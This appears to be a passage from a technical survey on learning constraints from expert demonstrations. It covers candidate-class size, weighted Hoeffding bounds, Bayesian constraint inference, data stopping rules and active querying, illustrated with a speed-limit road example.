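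The learner could use a larger class. With a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the elimination bound gives these numbers:

| What the learner assumes | Candidates | Trips |
|---|---|---|
| One limit everywhere | 13 | 56 |
| One limit in villages, one elsewhere | 169 | 82 |
| A separate limit on each of 20 stretches | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 543 |

The second class contains the true constraint and requires only 26 more trips than the first. The third also contains it, but if the recordings never cover three of the stretches, 2,197 candidates remain no matter how often the expert drives the other 17.

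### Experts who follow different rules

A class can also be too small because it assumes that all experts obey the same constraint. Suppose cars may drive at 100 and lorries at 80. The cars' speeds rule out every limit below 100 and the lorries' speeds rule out every limit above 80, so no single limit remains. A method that permits whatever any expert did would let lorries drive at 100.

Shah and colleagues' greedy search has this weakness. It considers only cells that no expert visited, so it cannot find a cell that is forbidden to one group but used by another. Their experiments don't test this, since all the experts share the same constraints. They do test a milder error, in which the experts have two sets of preferences but the model allows only one. Over 50 runs, allowing only one set lowered the share of selected constraints that were real from 86.9 to 85.7 per cent, and the share of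 true constraints found from 95.5 to 93.5 per cent. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, so the wrong assumption about preferences did little harm on that grid.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method that sorts the recordings by type of expert and learns a separate constraint for each type. This takes more data and assumes that the sorting is correct. With two types and 1,000 candidates for each, the Hoeffding bound is 565 tasks per type, or 1,130 in total, compared with 530 for a single shared constraint.

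### Giving candidates unequal weights

A learner can include both a small class and a large one, and give the simple candidates a larger share of the accepted failure probability.

Before seeing any data, the learner gives each candidate $c$ a weight $p(c)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a candidate's average score over $K$ tasks is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2K\epsilon^2}$. The earlier bound required this to be at most $\delta/N$ for every candidate. The weighted version requires

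$$2e^{-2K\epsilon^2} \le \delta\,p(c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad K \ge \frac{\ln\frac{1}{p(c)} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

The union bound still works, because the shares $\delta\,p(c)$ add up to at most $\delta$. If all $N$ weights are equal, $\ln(1/p(c))$ is $\ln N$ and the formula is the same as before.

Suppose there are 1,000 simple candidates and 1,000,000 complex ones. With a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, these are the numbers of tasks needed:

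| How the learner divides the weight | Simple constraint | Complex constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among all candidates | 876 | 876 |
| Half to each group | 565 | 910 |
| 99% to simple, 1% to complex | 531 | 1,106 |
| All to simple | 530 | Not covered |

With half the weight on each group, adding a million complex candidates raises the number of tasks needed to identify a simple constraint by only 35. The bound holds even if the weights aren't accurate beliefs, though a poor choice of weights means the learner needs more tasks. The learner needs only 1,221 tasks to identify even a candidate with a weight of one in a billion, but no amount of data can identify a constraint that the learner left out.

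The learner can also plan for classes it may need later by putting them in order and giving class $j$ a weight of $1/(j(j+1))$, which makes the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1, however long the list. If the version space for a single speed limit is empty, the learner moves to the next class and keeps its guarantee. Placing a class tenth on the list adds about 235 tasks to the number the learner would need if that class were the only one. The learner has to fix the order before it sees the data, because otherwise it could give the most weight to whichever candidate happened to fit.

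A sample of 565 tasks is enough to estimate a simple candidate's score reliably, but may not be enough to rule out complex rivals. The learner can choose between them by subtracting each candidate's margin of error from its score and comparing the results. After 565 tasks, the margin is 0.100 for a simple candidate and 0.127 for a complex one, so the complex one must score 0.027 higher to win. After 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.006 is enough. The preference for simplicity fades as data accumulate, whereas the threshold in Scobee and Sastry's method stays fixed. If two candidates score the same on every task, however, the choice depends on their weights no matter how much data the learner has.

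### What a probability distribution adds

Bayesian inference uses weights too, but treats them as beliefs and updates them. If $D$ is the set of demonstrations, the updated probability of a candidate, called its posterior, is

$$P(c \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid c)\,p(c)}{P(D)} .$$

Papadimitriou and colleagues apply this to constraints. Their method proposes a set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them, then calculates how probable the recordings would be if a noisy expert acted under that proposal. It repeats these steps in a random walk that spends more time on the more probable sets. It can also learn from partial trajectories and from experts who make mistakes.

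The nine-cell grid is small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. As before, the expert goes from D to F over the top, and the learner considers only trajectories of up to four steps. The table gives the probability that a cell is forbidden, for two different priors:

| Cell | 50% prior, one trip | 10% prior, one trip | 10% prior, two such trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 93% | 55% | 94% |
| H | 53% | 14% | 22% |

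The evidence about E is strong, so a second trip is enough to make up for the more sceptical prior. There is little evidence about H, so its probability stays much closer to its prior. The rise from 14 to 22 per cent also depends on assuming that the expert is noisy, since a second trip by an expert with a fixed habit would be no evidence about H.

If no demonstration can distinguish two constraints, their relative probabilities never change. If each cell has a 10 per cent prior probability of being forbidden, the inner cells of the solid ten-by-ten block would still be at 10 per cent after a million demonstrations, although all of them are forbidden. The posterior shows that the learner is uncertain about these cells, but the 10 per cent figure comes entirely from the prior.

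The method is also slow, because it has to calculate a new policy for each proposal, and it works mainly with discrete states. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids the repeated planning by having a person sort recordings into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The learner then only has to compare the rewards and penalties of the recorded trajectories. Three groups of ten recordings provide 300 pairwise comparisons across groups, but these overlap and contain much less information than 300 independent judgements. In the paper's navigation example, the two worse groups include recordings that enter forbidden regions, and such recordings may be unsafe to collect.

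### Are there enough demonstrations?

Subramanian and colleagues use a distribution over constraints to decide when to stop collecting data. The user chooses a confidence level and a target reward. A network compares each new trajectory with every expert recording and adds up the evidence that the trajectory is permitted or forbidden. These totals determine a beta distribution, and the learner takes its cautious value from that distribution. The learner then trains a policy under the resulting constraint. If the policy misses the target reward, the user collects more recordings and tries again.

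Confidence levels of 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent were tested with 150 recordings of the walking robot, and each run was repeated 50 times. Higher levels led to fewer violations but also less reward. Across the robot tasks, levels of 70 to 80 per cent gave the best balance. The predicted probabilities were also checked on 500 trajectories, half of them permitted. They matched the true labels better than the earlier variational method's predictions on four of five robots, and about equally well on the pendulum.

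These results support using the confidence level to adjust how cautious a policy is. They support the stopping rule less strongly, because it depends only on the reward. A constraint that is far too loose would let the policy reach the target easily, and the user, who doesn't know the true constraint, could not detect the violations. If the target is higher than any safe policy can earn, a correctly cautious learner will not reach it, and the rule will keep requiring more recordings that cannot help.

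Repeated recordings are another problem. Ten copies of one recording would multiply the totals behind the beta distribution by ten if the network stayed the same, even though the copies show nothing about places the expert never visited. A user should therefore check the variety of the recordings as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues also point out that such uncertainty-aware methods still need online data.

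### What to do when many candidates survive

Suppose the learner with a separate limit for each stretch has to use one of the three stretches that no expert has driven. The stretch is 5 km long and its true limit is 50, but every limit from 10 to 130 fits the data.

The learner could choose the simplest remaining candidate, which is similar to preferring the smallest set of constraints. The simplest assumption is that the limit is 100, as on most other roads. The crossing then takes three minutes, but the learner breaks the law. Choosing this way needs no further data and lets the learner attempt the task, but the learner cannot tell from the recordings how likely the assumption is to be wrong.

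Obeying every survivor means driving at 10, which takes half an hour instead of six minutes. This is safe as long as the true constraint is in the class. The strictest survivor determines how restricted the learner is, so a single extra candidate can make the task impossible. If the learner also considers that the road might be closed, it cannot use that stretch, and if there is no other road, it cannot reach its destination. The network trained on one maze task failed in a similar way when it put false walls over most of the goals.

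Weighting the candidates can prevent this. Suppose the learner accepts a 5 per cent risk of breaking the rule. If closure has a weight of 1 per cent and the 13 limits share the rest equally, the learner can ignore closure and drive at 10. If all 14 possibilities have equal weight, closure has a weight of 7 per cent and the learner must stay off the road. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* takes a less strict approach, which keeps the expected value of undemonstrated behaviour below that of demonstrated behaviour but doesn't forbid it. The learner can still do something the experts did not demonstrate when it has a strong enough reason. This makes more tasks possible, but the learner is no longer guaranteed to obey every surviving candidate.

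The third response is to gather data that distinguish the surviving candidates. One demonstration on the unfamiliar stretch would take the expert six minutes and reveal the limit. Driving at 10 wastes 24 minutes per crossing, so the demonstration would save more time than it takes on the learner's first crossing. If no expert is available, or no possible task distinguishes the surviving candidates, the learner must use one of the other two responses.

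*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* tests this approach. Its learner represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and draws several possible constraints from it. For each one, it requests trips that are likely to touch the boundary where it is most uncertain. The paper compares this with choosing the start and goal at random. These are the shares of test points that each learner misclassified:

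| System | Chosen trips | Random trips |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0.00% | 0.88% |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass obstacle | 0.81% | 5.77% |

Most of the improvement on the unicycle was near the edges of the obstacles, where random trips provide little evidence. An optimiser produced the demonstrations in these four tests. A human expert would need to be able to refuse requests, because the learner could request a start or goal whose estimated probability of being safe was only 55 per cent, or 30 per cent in some cases.

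Research on unknown rewards uses the same approach. The learner in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requests demonstrations from the starting states it expects to reveal the most about the reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a posterior both to find policies that work well despite the remaining uncertainty and to gather data that reduces the uncertainty where it matters. On the road network, uncertainty matters only on the stretches the learner will use. If the learner needs just one of the three unrecorded stretches, one more demonstration is enough, even though 169 candidates for the other two would remain.
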